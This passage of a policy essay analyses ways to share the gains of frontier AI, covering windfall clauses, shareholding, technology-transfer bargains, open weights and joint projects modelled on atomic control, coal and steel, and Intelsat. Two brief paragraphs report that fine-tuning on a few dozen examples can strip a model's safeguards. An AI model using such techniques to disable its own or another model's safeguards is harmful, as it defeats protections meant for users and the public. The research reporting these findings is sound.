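Without a clause, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 in a race where *e* is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the companies agree to give away three-quarters of the prize and *a* is 0.2, *e* falls to about 0.15. This is less than the leader's advantage, so the leader chooses full safety. Instead of a 40% chance of the whole prize, it is now certain to receive 85% of the prize's value, made up of the 25% it keeps and donations it values at 60% of the prize. Its rival's expected payoff rises from 20% to 72.5% of the prize's value.

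Companies can also gain by signing before they know who is ahead. Suppose there are two companies, *e* is 0.5, and each draws its capability at random from a range twice as wide as the capability it would give up to be fully safe. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each company expects a payoff worth 58% of the prize. If both promise to give away the entire prize, the risk disappears, and both are better off as long as a donated dollar is worth at least 58 cents to them. With five companies, the race is more dangerous, and a donated dollar only needs to be worth 33 cents to them.

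Once a leader has emerged, its interest in a clause depends on how far ahead it is. A leader whose advantage is at least *e* would choose full safety anyway, so a clause would cost it money with no benefit. A leader with a slightly smaller advantage may accept only a small pledge. In the example with a three-quarters pledge, any leader with more than an 85% chance of avoiding disaster on its own would prefer no clause. Bova and colleagues find that in other cases companies are often more willing to sign once they know who is ahead, because they can choose the smallest pledge that makes the leader fully safe.

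O'Keefe and colleagues, by contrast, expect a company to become less willing to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall. They count what the company would pay, while Bova and colleagues also count the disaster it would avoid. A leading company that thinks the danger is small will probably behave as O'Keefe and colleagues expect.

The leader most likely to refuse is thus the one furthest ahead. In this model its refusal does little harm, because it has room to be careful, but for a body meant to limit power that refusal is the worst case, because that leader has the best chance of sole control. The model also assumes that the winner pays what it promised.

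### Owning part of the winner

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with people and governments around the world owning their shares. Outsiders could then buy part of the winning company in advance. He focuses on what he calls transformative AI, roughly AGI capable enough that its full deployment could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security. He regards today's industry as an imperfect version of his model, since investors in many countries can already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and the main chip suppliers.

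In his fullest example, a single American company leads. Rival powers may invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Anyone can buy ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Shares with 10 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and shares with 1,000 votes to founders and other key parties. The board would meet more often than usual and have its own resources for internal oversight.

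Bostrom's vote numbers are only illustrative, but they can separate income from control almost completely. Suppose 90% of the shares carry one vote each, 9% carry 10 and 1% carry 1,000. Holders of the 1,000-vote shares would receive 1% of the profits and cast 85% of the votes, while holders of the one-vote shares would receive 90% of the profits and cast under 8% of the votes.

The single-company version would also make control of the company more valuable. Governments might subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive competition law so that it could buy those competitors. A large lead could give the company time for safety work, but anyone who gained control of it would face few competitors. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. If there were several, investors could hold shares in all the likely winners.

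Bostrom argues for shareholding partly by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. An American state project modelled on the Manhattan Project would exclude about 96% of the world's people. A joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would need large public budgets, and its multinational staff would make secrets hard to keep. He considers Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network, closer to his model because it paid returns to investors. But any new treaty body would take a long time to negotiate, today's developers would probably resist it, and its rules would be untested. He concedes that governments might find an Intelsat-style body more legitimate, and that under his own plan the United States would tax the profits before foreign shareholders received anything.

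Bostrom also thinks property rights may be more reliable than treaties. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy should continue after the war unless both sides ended it, but Congress ended it in 1946. Under American law, a later statute can override even a ratified treaty, and the treaty partner then has no remedy in American courts. The Constitution, by contrast, requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it.

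That protection has been weakest in national emergencies. Bostrom notes that sanctions laws have let the United States freeze or seize foreign-owned assets. A US committee can also block foreign investments or restrict the investors' votes and access to information. A Chinese fund that owned a fifth of the leading AI company would be an obvious target for both measures.

### Who collects

Under a windfall clause, the company signs a contract with distributors, which are organisations that receive the money and pass it on. The distributors can sue if the company does not pay. Under Bostrom's plan, shareholders collect dividends. A tax would be simpler and probably easier to enforce, but the revenue would go mainly to the country where the company is based. In an earlier paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argue that paying people in other countries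 could reduce international rivalry over the benefits of AI.

A country could also collect through a public fund. Norway has saved more than $1 trillion of its oil income this way, but it controls its own oil fields. Most countries have no frontier developer to tax, so their funds would have to buy shares. One percent of Anthropic would cost almost $10 billion at its 2026 valuation. A fund that pays the market price is buying insurance, because the fund gains if the company wins and may lose heavily if the company does not. Buying new shares would also give the company more money to race with, so one reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that countries buy only existing shares on the stock market.

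Poor countries would need someone else to pay. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global AI development fund as ways to share the proceeds. It distinguishes these from sharing the technology itself, and finds that people support benefit sharing for different reasons. Sharing money suits those who want faster growth in poorer countries, but does less for those who want countries to shape their own AI, since a country can receive a dividend and still depend entirely on foreign models.

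Some governments support benefit sharing because it can win them partners. A powerful state could pay countries to follow agreed safety rules, but Dennis and colleagues warn that it could also use the payments to push them into policies against their interests. A joint fund could reduce this danger by setting in advance the grounds for stopping a payment and letting no single member decide that they have been met.

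Similar schemes have a poor record. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out that countries that give researchers access to their genetic resources usually do not receive the benefits in return, including products for use in pandemics. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the United States and China to use AI benefit sharing to compete for influence, much as they use foreign aid. They want countries with some bargaining power, such as India with its large market, to demand better terms.

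Countries without such power have little to threaten anyone with. Under the compliance condition, a party with no chance of seizing sole control will stay in even if its share is zero. The case for paying it more is moral. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. The paper leaves open how to fund this while still rewarding innovation. A body could fund these benefits from the same pool it uses to slow a race, but it would then slow the race less.

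### If the winner refuses to pay

Lawyers can close many of the ordinary loopholes in a windfall clause. A company might move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole group. The company might also sell its AI systems to one that has not signed the clause, but the sale price would count as profit. A company that has signed cannot lawfully pay dividends out of money it owes under the clause.

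A harder problem, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept, is that any company owing large sums under the clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries, making the company pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving the distributors access to any AI system that would help the company in court. The last measure would require the company to share some of its AI capability so that the distributors could enforce its promise to share money.

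Shares have an advantage over a promise because the owner already holds them when the company wins. If wealthy and influential people in the host country also own shares, they have a reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom would add physical protection by placing some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would shut down if too few arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to stay silent to shut the data centres down.

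Such a threat works only while the company needs those data centres. If its own government copied the model weights to machines without the shutdown mechanism, the foreign governments would lose their leverage. Recipients of a dividend from a much stronger payer can therefore rely on it only as long as they control something the payer needs.

### What money cannot offset

A winner that pays everything it owes still keeps its military and political advantages. Suppose AGI would bring its owner an income of 100, and a rival country holds 20% of the leading American company. After a 21% American profits tax, the country would receive at most 15.8 if that company won. If only income mattered, the shares would reduce what the country gains by winning with its own AGI, rather than losing to the company, from 100 to 84.2, or by 15.8%. If military and political advantages were worth another 100,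 the gain would fall from 200 to 184.2, or by only 7.9%. Bostrom accepts that shareholding would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

Income sharing should work better on companies, because more of what they gain from sole control is income, though some founders may care more about being first or being in charge. Income could also matter less as a motive as AI makes everyone richer. Bostrom imagines a future so wealthy that one donor could give every living person ten solar systems. Few people would then need more money, but some would still want to have more than others, and payments to everyone can't satisfy that wish.

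Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe an older case of sole control. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept the design secret for more than three generations. A share of the family's fees would not have helped a woman whose surgeon had no forceps. A government whose hospitals or power grid are open to attack by a foreign AI system might likewise feel that a dividend does not help it.

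Compensation after the fact has the same limit. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux, in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion, because they want the land. Britain might have won compensation in 1946 if it had owned shares in a company that made the atomic bomb. But it would still have lacked the bomb, and would probably have built its own, as it did.

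## Sharing technology and access

A government that wants the capability itself, as Britain did in 1946, might settle for something close to what the leader has. Sole control of the best system is worth less if others have a substitute that can do most of the same things, because customers can buy elsewhere and rivals can defend themselves better. In the compliance condition, a substitute lowers *v*, the yield from sole control. It can also raise *p* for a follower, which may then be close enough to try for the lead. A leader therefore has to decide how much to share as well as whether to share.

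### A bargain between a leader and a follower

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this decision. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not build weapons. Stafford and Trager describe the paper as preliminary, but readers can recalculate its main example from the numbers in it.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. Each discovery earns income in every later period. The states split that income if both have the discovery, and otherwise the leader keeps all of it. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the follower, who can use it without risking a failure because the leader has already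 tested it.

Eventually one discovery proves decisive, but nobody knows in advance which one. The state that makes it first gains a permanent benefit, and the other suffers a permanent loss. Stafford and Trager call this discovery transformative AI, meaning any breakthrough that changes the strategic situation.

Without an agreement, the two states usually race until one wins or the follower falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the decisive discovery. If the leader misses a transfer or the follower does any research, both return to racing permanently.

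The follower receives a growing stock of knowledge from the leader without funding research, and the leader is certain to win. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. The leader also gives up less than it appears to by sharing, since a follower that kept racing would make the same discoveries itself at about the same rate.

### Why the gap matters

In the example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery earns 0.9 per period and has a 10% chance of being the decisive one. Each state that does research causes failures that cost both states an average of 0.25 per period. The winner gains 1 in every later period, and the loser loses 4. Both states multiply next period's value by 0.95, so a permanent income of 1 per period is worth 20 in total.

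When the leader hands over a discovery, its income from that discovery falls from 0.9 to 0.45 a period, for a total loss of 9 (0.45 × 20). The leader will hand over the discovery only if avoiding a race is worth more than 9 to it. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following results.

| Gap in discoveries | Value to the leader of avoiding a race | Leader's gain after paying 9 | Follower's gain from the bargain | Result |
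|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 3.3 | −4.1 | The follower races |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 5.8 | The leader stops sharing |

The leader and the follower both prefer sharing discoveries only when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the follower has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

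Sharing can also narrow the gap between the two states. If a leader three discoveries ahead handed over one extra discovery when it signed, the gap would fall to two and both states would prefer to cooperate. A leader four ahead would have to hand over two, and would lose more than it gained.

The gap matters less under other assumptions. If ordinary discoveries earn little, a follower that is far behind will stop researching even without a deal. If failures are very harmful, the leader will share however far ahead it is, to keep the follower from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries earn a great deal, the two will race whatever the gap.

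A body that made losing less painful, for example by sharing income, could remove the leader's reason to share technology. If losing reduces a side's payoff by only 1 a period instead of 4, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it no longer fears a race enough to share technology to avoid one. The follower might be able to restore the bargain by paying for each transfer, because in this case it gains more from the bargain than the leader loses. Higher stakes can also prevent the bargain. If losing reduces the payoff by 10, the bargain works only at a gap of three or four, since a closer follower would rather race. With a gap of two, it works only if the reduction is between about 3 and 5.8 a period.

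### Why cash can fail where technology works

If the leader pays the follower to stop researching but shares no technology, the follower falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes. The leader will pay less to avoid a race as the follower's chance of winning one declines. Eventually the follower would be too far behind to race, and the leader could stop paying.

The follower can foresee this, so it would resume racing just before it reached that point. The leader, knowing this, would stop paying a little earlier, and the follower would respond by racing earlier still. This reasoning can repeat until the deal fails even at the start. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the follower could take the money and race anyway.

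Technology transfers keep the gap between leader and follower constant, so the follower can still punish a leader that stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far off. In other cases, only a cash deal works. For example, when discoveries are slow, payments may last long enough to satisfy the follower.

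The advantage depends on the model's assumption that a follower can resume research at full speed after years of doing none. This may not hold for AI, because a real country's researchers might have left and its chips might be out of date. The bargain would be more reliable if the follower could keep its research teams working on permitted subjects, which Stafford and Trager suggest a real agreement might allow.

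They also test what happens when one side cannot see the other's actions. A follower may still choose not to research in secret if the decisive discovery is distant or failures are likely, since it would have to pay for the research and an accident might expose it. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise one transfer every few periods instead. That arrangement may collapse by accident, because the follower cannot tell a leader that is cheating from one that has had no discoveries to share.

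### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager compare their model with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. These states promised to give them up eventually, but the treaty set no date. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and they received a right to civilian nuclear technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union had not planned to offer that right. By the end of 1966 they had agreed only to forbid the transfer of weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with them and countries without. Some of these countries had bargaining power, because US intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers gave way, and Article IV of the treaty commits members to "the fullest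 possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think the bargain is one reason, along with others such as allies' promises of protection. The historian Dane Swango disputes that it was a bargain. He argues that the United States did not feel committed to helping members when it joined the treaty, and notes that it also shared nuclear technology with some non-members. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help.

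Scholars also disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance spread the ability to make weapons. Stafford and Trager cite work by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggesting that states that receive nuclear assistance are more likely to seek and acquire weapons. But Fuhrmann also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers responded by requiring membership of non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of assistance then persuaded some states to join the treaty.

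These findings can all be true. Help with reactors can make a bomb easier to build, while the fear of losing that help gives a government a reason not to build one. But it is hard to separate cause from effect, because governments that want a bomb may seek more help, and those that don't may join nonproliferation agreements more readily. An AI agreement would be safer if it made assistance conditional on membership from the start. Nuclear suppliers generally imposed that condition only after 1974.

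The nuclear case is a weaker guide to sole control. Several states already had the bomb, so the treaty protected a small group of holders and did not have to prevent a monopoly. It could also offer reactors while forbidding weapons. Frontier AI is harder to divide because the same model can repair software or attack it. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that divide their resources between production and arms, and finds that a leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share older work instead, either by handing over all its research up to a certain date or by releasing particular advances on a schedule.

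### Use through an interface

A leader can share AI without sharing any research. The developer keeps the model weights on its own computers and guarantees that others can send requests to the model. Countries with no large data centres could start using it immediately. The developer could also watch for misuse and close the account of anyone who tried to make a weapon.

Such access has much the same weakness as cash. The follower learns little about how to build the next model, though it can learn something by training on the outputs, and it loses the benefit if the supplier cuts it off. The American order that cut off foreign users of Fable 5 took effect within hours. A guarantee of access would be stronger if foreign members received each new version on the same day as domestic customers, and if a third country hosted a second copy that the supplier's government could not shut down on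 its own.

An interface does not stop all misuse either. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used this service to weaken the safeguards of an older OpenAI model with as few as 10 examples, for less than $0.20. A developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning or check the examples first, but users would then be less able to adapt the model to their own languages and needs.

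### Shared compute

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips as the reward for joining an agreement. States would regulate frontier AI at home, and an international agency would certify their rules. Only certified states could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and wider access to AI.

A follower keeps more independence if it receives chips rather than access through an interface, because it can use the chips to train its own models. The suppliers keep some influence, since chips become less useful as they age and the follower will want new ones. These suppliers also have fewer competitors than nuclear suppliers do. Belfield notes that each internationally controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

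A country could use its allocated chips to train a dangerous model. In response, Belfield proposes tracking chips and inspecting data centres, a safeguard that depends on the quality of the inspections. For most countries, the more immediate problem is the scale of frontier training. Belfield expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could require tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity. A small country could run and adapt models with its allocation, but it would have to pool chips with others to threaten the leader with a race.

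### The Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to its members. The proposal is modeled partly on Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies, and on the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel.

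The Collaborative could charge less than private companies and adapt systems to places those companies neglect. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest that it could make falling behind in an AI race less dangerous, because countries that lost would still have access to strong systems through a neutral group. It could offer membership to countries that agreed to regulate AI or restrict its military use. Its experts could also use their early access to repair weaknesses in power grids and other infrastructure before attackers found them.

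Ho and colleagues raise two serious objections to their own proposal. First, many countries lack the electricity, training and local businesses to benefit from AI, so access alone may do little for them. Second, systems powerful enough to protect members could also help someone attack, and thieves might copy the weights. They suggest strict limits on the movement of weights and a clear mandate that all members understand. They would also consider excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

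Excluding those states makes the Collaborative safer but less useful for preventing a race, because the states that other members trust least are often the ones with the most reason to build a rival system. As a possible compromise, the Collaborative could let them use its models under supervision without giving them the weights.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, so open weights are the most dependable form of sharing, at least for models already released. They also limit what a monopolist can charge, since customers can run the open model instead. Gomes, who advises Brazil's Federal District government, argues that open weights are one of the few ways for poorer countries to have AI that no foreign company can switch off. According to research he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 have the graphics chips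 that AI needs.

The main objection is that criminals and hostile governments can download the weights too. Gomes reports a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. He replies that closed models are also vulnerable when developers allow fine-tuning. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can notice an attack and block the customer, which is impossible once someone has downloaded the weights.

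Gomes's stronger argument is that when governments restrict access, people may move to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers or hidden systems that nobody supervises. US prosecutors, for example, broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes would allow wide distribution of weights but build checks into the chips that run them. Those checks would not cover chips already in use or small models running on ordinary computers. But the checks might work for the largest models, which need many new chips and matter most for sole control.

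Open weights also give a follower a finished model without the research findings needed to train the next one, so Gan's result about immediate publication does not apply to open weights. A follower that depends on another company's open models cannot be sure that the company will keep releasing them.

| Form of sharing | What the follower keeps if sharing stops | Whether the supplier can stop misuse |
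|---|---|---|
| Interface | Nothing, except what it has learned | Often, by refusing requests or closing accounts |
| Compute | Chips already delivered | Partly, by withholding new chips |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Whatever systems the Collaborative holds itself | Often, if the Collaborative keeps the weights |
| Open weights | Every model already published | No |

An agreement could combine these. The leader might publish the weights of older models once testers had judged them safe, offer the newest models through an interface, and give followers enough compute to keep their own researchers working. If the leader stopped sharing, followers would lose access to the newest models, but their researchers could still build on the older ones.

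### What an older model is worth

A substitute that is a few months behind the leading model is worth more when progress is slow. CAISI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 (460 points in about eight months) implies progress of roughly 58 points per month. At that rate, the recent four-month lag of the best open models is worth about 230 points. Since the odds of solving a task triple every 200 points, the leader's odds would be about 3.5 times the substitute's. If the leader solved a task 90% of the time, the substitute would solve it about 72% of the time.

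If leads stay short, a substitute of this quality should remove much of the leader's pricing power. Customers would still pay extra for the leader's model on tasks where failure is expensive, but only for a few months. The military advantage would probably shrink less. A defender could use the older model to find many of the flaws in its software, but an attacker with the newer model may need only one that the defender missed.

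If the leader's own AI systems tripled its pace of research and it still shared everything four months late, the substitute would be a year of ordinary progress behind, or about 690 points. On the task that the leader's model solves 90% of the time, the substitute would succeed only about 17% of the time. It would have lost most of its value even though the leader had kept to the agreed delay.

These figures are only a rough guide because they extrapolate from one pair of models and ignore differences between subjects. They suggest that an agreement should measure the delay in capability instead of months. In the example, the leader would have to cut the delay from four months to about 40 days to keep the substitute equally close. The members could require a transfer whenever independent tests showed that the gap had passed an agreed number of points, although a leader could avoid this by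 hiding its best model.

Even a constant gap may not be enough if one discovery is decisive. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader never has to share that discovery, and the follower accepts a permanent loss because racing would be worse. The bargain makes the race safer and spreads the benefits of earlier AI, but the winner still gets the whole final prize. To reduce that prize, the followers would need some control over the frontier system before the decisive discovery.

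## Holding the capability jointly

A joint project is a body through which several states own, govern or build frontier AI together. Followers that own and run the frontier system with the leader have some control over it before any decisive discovery. A joint project lowers the payoff to control only if a member that seized everything on its own territory would end up with little more than the others still had. States have tried to share control of uranium, coal and steel, and communications satellites, with very different results.

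### Atomic plants on everyone's soil

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials expected the monopoly to fade within five to 20 years. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out how the United States could give up the monopoly safely. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a public power agency), wrote it with help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

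Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the plants that make bomb material, and the stockpiles. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run research and power reactors under licence, using "denatured" fuel that would need difficult processing before it could be used in bombs.

The committee concluded that inspection alone would fail. An inspector in a national plant would have to work out whether the owner was secretly diverting material. But if only the Authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also has the Authority's staff do their own research, because inspectors who only policed others would soon fail to recognise new dangers.

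The Authority could not defend its plants against the country hosting them, and the committee thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The charter would instead spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. Suppose five countries each host a fifth of the plants. A country that seizes its fifth can start making bombs, but so can each of the other four, which together have four times its capacity. Spreading the plants therefore lowers *v*, the yield from sole control, in the compliance condition.

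A seizure would also give warning. Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, estimated in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country might need 12 months to build a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. A joint AI project would have no such delay, because a government that captures a data centre where a model is already running can use the model the same day.

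Equal shares may also give less protection in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious plateau. If two states start with the same model and the same number of chips, one could still end up far ahead by improving its model faster.

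### Why the atomic plan failed

Baruch kept the Authority and the spread of plants but added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The original report had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Delegates applauded Baruch's speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

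The two sides also disagreed about who should act first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in six months of debate. The Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

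The order of steps mattered because the plan protected the parties unequally until it was complete. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that the United States would have atomic plants on its soil throughout the transition, and would therefore be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. The same arrangement would have required the Soviet government to admit foreign surveyors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The finished system might have left nobody with an advantage, but the United States would have held all of the advantage during the several years of transition.

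A better sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes: conflicting interests around the world, mistrust that had grown since early 1945, and an American administration that had lost hope by mid-1946. Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

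Nobody ever spread the plants, so the episode doesn't test whether doing so would have deterred a seizure. It is better evidence of how hard it is to persuade a rival to disarm first. The leader in a joint AI project could ask followers for less trust by building shared data centres abroad before they close their own programmes, and by handing over control of the weights in steps that match their concessions.

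### Coal and steel

France faced a milder version of the problem after the Second World War. West Germany's recovery depended on the coal and steel of the Ruhr, which had helped arm Germany against France in both world wars. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel production under a common authority, so that war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as members.

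Ownership of the mines and mills did not change. A High Authority of nine people, who took no instructions from their governments, could tax production, fine companies and require them to report investment plans in advance. Member countries removed tariffs on each other's coal and steel, which gave French steelmakers more secure access to the German coke they needed.

The Community did little to physically prevent a seizure. The Ruhr remained in West Germany, and the High Authority had no soldiers. A German government that took back full control would have kept every mine, but it would have lost markets and alarmed its neighbours long before it could use the extra steel to build an army. The Community therefore lowered the gain from seizure mainly through trade and information. Allied troops were also stationed in West Germany, and all six governments feared the Soviet Union, so the Community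 was not solely responsible for the peace that followed.

Its powers also proved weaker when members' interests clashed. During a coal glut in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers over production, and the member governments refused. An AI body that supervised existing data centres without owning them would be easier to set up than a new Atomic Development Authority, but its power over a member would be only as strong as that member's need for the others' chips, customers or data.

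### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the closest precedent for a joint project that a dominant country chose to lead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces it to a 1962 American law that set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

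Members paid for the system and voted roughly in proportion to how much they would use it. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But 14 kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support for these decisions. If members still disagreed after 60 days about a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which stopped the Europeans from blocking such decisions indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

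The allies had little bargaining power. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They still obtained satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to all the inventions and technical data, and the right to own the ground stations in their territory. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, if their price and quality were competitive.

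The United States had accepted a temporary majority in exchange for a quick start. The interim agreements also committed it to negotiate permanent ones, which it expected to be less favourable. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and ended the American majority on schedule, capping the country's vote at 40% however much it used the system. COMSAT handed over management by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional networks.

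The United States had less reason to seize the satellite network than a leader in AI would have. A satellite link across an ocean needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the land on the far side. If the United States had taken the satellites for itself, it would have had few partners to communicate with. Armed forces used separate satellites, so a seizure would also have brought little military advantage. By contrast, a government that has an AI model's weights and enough compute can use the model at home for as long as it likes, without a foreign partner.

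### MacAskill's plan

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a very concrete design for a joint project, modelled on Intelsat. MacAskill warns that many of the details are bound to be wrong. His note with Hadshar on world government described how a joint project might come to dominate.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and companies could buy shares in the project.

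| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it stops training frontier models and does not attack members, including by hacking. These countries share the 10%, with half split equally and half divided by population. They can also trade in AI products and use the project's models cheaply but with restrictions, and members promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that keep building frontier models on their own lose all AI-related trade.

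The project would hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The project would seek a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

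MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. If the investors also covered the 10% set aside for countries in good standing, the United States would pay about $578 billion for a run of that size. The other eight founders would together pay about $167 billion, an average of $21 billion each, which would be a heavy burden for New Zealand.

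The American share of the profits would not be enough to keep the United States in the project. A government with a 90% chance of seizing the project's whole value, at a cost of 10% of that value, needs an 80% share to prefer staying, and the United States gets 52%. On these illustrative numbers, the voting rules, split weights and shutdown switches would have to either cut the chance of a successful seizure to about 62% or cut what it yields to about 69% of the total value.

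### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include which goals and limits to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

With 52% of the votes, the United States would be 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds. But shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23% on offer, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It would then have two-thirds by itself, and the count of founders would be the only remaining restraint on it.

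The wording of MacAskill's draft treaty implies this rescaling but does not state it. The draft sets vote share "in proportion to equity", gives companies no votes, and requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If company shares counted as permanent abstentions instead, the United States would stay at 52%.

The 10% for countries in good standing could make the American majority even larger. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests that non-members cannot vote with their part of the 10%. If none of the 10% carries votes, the results are as follows.

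| Who holds the last 23% | US votes if the 10% carries votes | US votes if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

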